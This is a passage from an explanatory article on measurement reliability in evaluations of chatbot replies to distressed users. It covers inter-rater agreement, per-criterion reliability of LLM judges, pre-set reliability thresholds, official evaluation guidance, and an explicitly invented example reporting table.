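| Level B | 16 | 2 | 0 | 25 | 95% (85% to 99%) | 0.90 |

This is a clear improvement on an alpha of 0.17. The kappas also suit the analysis, which uses one person's codes rather than a consensus. The paper gives the full counts, so readers can see that the second coder was stricter in all nine disagreements.

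Sterna and colleagues conclude that their counts may be slight overestimates, but the overestimate for Level A seems more than slight. The second coder rejected 7 of the adjudicator's 24 positive Level A codes, or 29%. At that rate, the study's 118 Level A replies would fall to about 84. Because the sample of codes is so small, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

The main finding about Level B depends much less on how strict the coder is. The three Claude 4.5 models told the user to step away on 23 to 28 days each, and the GPT-5.1 models never did. A stricter coder would remove a few of Claude's days and leave GPT-5.1 at zero. But GPT-4o's count comes from a single reply, which a stricter coder might have rejected. The second round also covered only replies that a student had flagged, so it couldn't find recommendations that all four students had missed.

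The study also shows how testing several outcomes makes it harder to establish significance. Sterna and colleagues made three planned comparisons between groups of models on each of four milestones, two of which depend on Level B, for a total of 12 tests. The Claude 4.5 models differed from all the others with p = 0.0022 on every milestone, which a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests raises only to 0.026. The same models differed from older Claude models with p-values from 0.018 to 0.036. With so few models, 0.018 was the lowest p-value this second comparison could produce, so even the largest possible difference could not have remained significant after the correction.

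### Seven criteria and 25 seeds

A judge's reliability can vary just as much from one criterion to the next. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven yes-or-no criteria for replies to users with psychosis. Four models replied to 16 messages adapted from clinical case descriptions, giving 64 answers. Two people without clinical training rated every answer on every criterion, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen and Kimi K2, rated the same answers.

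With all criteria pooled, kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. For single criteria, it ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini on whether the answer failed to suggest professional help. When the three judges voted, kappa was 0.97 on that criterion but only 0.34 on whether the answer embellished the user's delusion.

A developer who relied on the overall figure might trust these judges to detect one of the most worrying behaviours, even though their vote on it matched the human consensus poorly. Arawjo's minimum for a worthwhile judge corresponds to a kappa of about 0.41.

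The low value could come from the judges or from the criterion itself. Reese and colleagues suggest that "embellishes" is relatively abstract and hard to tie to specific behaviour. The two human raters' agreement on this criterion would help show which explanation is right, but the paper gives only their pooled kappa of 0.80. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, a kappa of 0.80 would mean about 45 disagreements in 448 pairs of ratings. If 20 of those were about embellishment, the human kappa for that criterion would be about 0.38.

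Reese and colleagues ran each judge with 25 sampling seeds so that the results wouldn't depend on a single seed. The 64 answers, the criteria and the human labels stayed the same in every run, and the judges ran at a temperature of zero, where the seed has almost no effect. The 25 runs could therefore show numerical noise in the judges' output, but not how much the kappas would change with other answers or other human raters.

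That uncertainty is considerable. For example, if a judge matched the consensus on 80% of 64 answers and chance agreement was 70%, kappa would be 0.33, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.66. The interval would probably be wider because there are four answers to each message. Even with the perfect result for referral, the true match rate could be 94%. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the kappas for single criteria may change with a larger sample.

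### What to do with an unreliable outcome

Adding raters is the simplest remedy when their errors are independent. Based on the single-rater ICCs in Sterna and colleagues' study, raising the reliability of the average score to 0.80 would take 7 raters for emotional support, 9 for confidence and 11 for psychoeducation. Adding three more students might be feasible for emotional support. But if the raters disagree about what the scale means, a larger panel will only give a more stable average of different interpretations. Voting by three judges didn't make the embellishment criterion reliable.

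Rewriting the item is better when raters understand it differently, as they did with the flag. The team should test the new wording on answers outside the main analysis. Reese and colleagues reworded the criteria on which their raters had agreed poorly, then tested the new wording on three extra messages. Ratings made under the old wording can't be combined with those made under the new wording. Han and Kim's experiment with judges suggests that clearer wording can make raters agree on a reading that nobody intended, so someone has to decide what the item should mean before rewriting it.

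Adjudication suits outcomes with a factual answer, such as whether a reply recommended professional help. It resolves each disputed case, but the final codes then depend on one person or one discussion. To estimate the reliability of those codes, the team needs a second, independent adjudication of at least a subset, as Sterna and colleagues arranged. Reese and colleagues did not check their consensus labels this way.

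Some outcomes are too important to leave out even though their ratings are unreliable. A team can label these results exploratory, meaning they suggest questions for another study but don't support conclusions in this one. The label has to affect how the team writes the paper, because most readers will treat an exploratory result like any other if it appears in the abstract or in the name of a main finding.

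The last option is to remove the item from the interpretation, which makes sense when the item can't be fixed and new ratings would cost too much. The ratings and their reliability coefficient should still appear in an appendix, so readers can see what the team measured and why it stopped relying on it.

### Fixing the rule before the results are known

Removing outcomes after the fact can give researchers another way to get the results they want. A team that dislikes its result for tone can point to a low alpha and drop it, while keeping an equally unreliable outcome that supports its hypothesis. Nothing suggests that Sterna and colleagues did this, but they state no cut-off, so readers can't rule it out. The psychological interpretation scale contributes to the paper's conclusions despite an alpha of 0.49.

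Researchers should set the minimum reliability for a secondary outcome before scoring starts, and someone who doesn't know which model wrote which answer or how the models compare should apply it. They can base this minimum on the size of the study. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63/R answers per model, where R is the reliability, so a study with 100 answers per model needs a reliability of at least 0.63, while one with 250 needs only about 0.25.

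The rule should also allow for the uncertainty of the coefficient. If two raters score 100 answers and the ICC is 0.60, its 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. With a single cut-off at 0.60, an outcome with exactly that reliability would pass or fail more or less by chance. Three bands work better:

- If the whole interval is above the threshold, the team analyses the outcome as planned.
- If the interval includes the threshold, the results are exploratory.
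- If the whole interval is below it, the team publishes the ratings but draws no conclusions from them.

A difference between the models raises the reliability coefficient, which can bias the choice of outcomes even when the models' names are hidden. Suppose true tone scores have a variance of 0.5 within each model and the error variance is 1. If the two models have the same average, reliability is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If their averages differ by 2 points, the variance between answers rises to 1.5 and reliability to 0.60. The raters are equally precise in both cases, but a rule that drops outcomes with reliability below 0.50 would keep the outcome where the models differ and drop the one where they don't. Published secondary outcomes would then include too few null results.

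To avoid this, the team can subtract each model's average before calculating the coefficient. But the coefficient can then be low because each model's answers are all alike, as with the four models whose alphas were below zero. The rule should therefore also set a limit, in scale points, on the standard error of measurement, and keep any outcome within that limit even if its coefficient is low.

### What official guidance asks for

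Official guidance on automated grading is recent and mostly general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark evaluations. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". According to Arawjo, NIST asks evaluators for confidence intervals in the draft, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, in proposed guidance, asks for "error mitigation" when a language model is the judge. Arawjo complains that such guidance often leaves the choice of method to evaluators.

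The United States and Canada also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guide for outside evaluators, builds on the NIST draft and is more specific about graders. It recommends that automated scoring be "validated against human judgements on a representative sample", that evaluators check the grader for bias and calibration, and that they measure the components of a concept separately where they can. Together, these recommendations imply that evaluators should check the grader separately for each component, but none states this explicitly.

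The guide mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, and most ratings of chatbots' replies to distressed users fall into these excluded categories. The advice on graders applies equally to those ratings, but an evaluator who reads the scope strictly has no duty to follow it. NAAIMES also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

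Arawjo's own checklist is more demanding. It calls for a measure of agreement between the judge and humans for each condition and each outcome, based on at least 30 human ratings. The same answers can be used for every outcome, so a study of two models and four outcomes would need human ratings of 60 answers on all four. The checklist also covers the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, how the team chose the answers for human rating, and how it combined scores from several people. Current practice falls far short of this. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

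### A model reporting table

The table below reports an invented study of the four outcomes in the opening example. One clinician scored 1,000 answers, and the analysis uses those single ratings. The same clinician rescored a random sample of 200 answers, and a second clinician scored the same 200. The team set a threshold of 0.60 in advance for agreement between the two clinicians. The table gives absolute-agreement ICCs for harm and tone and Cohen's kappa for the other two outcomes, all with 95% intervals.

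| | Overall harm | Human referral | Tone | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Primary | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |
| Scale | 1 to 10 | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | Yes or no |
| Scores in the full set | Mean 3.1, SD 2.0 | 70% yes | Mean 3.9, SD 0.8 | 4% yes |
| Same clinician again | 0.86 (0.82 to 0.89) | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.97) | 0.62 (0.53 to 0.70) | 0.74 (0.49 to 0.98) |
| Second clinician | 0.78 (0.72 to 0.83) | 0.81 (0.72 to 0.90) | 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47) | 0.61 (0.32 to 0.90) |
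| Both clinicians yes / both no / split | – | 132 / 52 / 16 | – | 5 / 189 / 6 |
| Second clinician's average difference | −0.1 points | None | +0.3 points | None |
| Standard error of measurement | 0.9 points | – | 0.6 points | – |
| Decision under the rule | Analyse | Analyse | Draw no conclusions | Exploratory |

The first clinician was fairly consistent about tone but often disagreed with the second, so the team should check how each understood the item before paying for more raters. For warnings, the two clinicians agreed on 97% of answers, but the first rated only 8 answers in the subset "yes". A stratified subset with more "yes" answers would give better evidence of whether that outcome is reliable than another 200 answers drawn at random.
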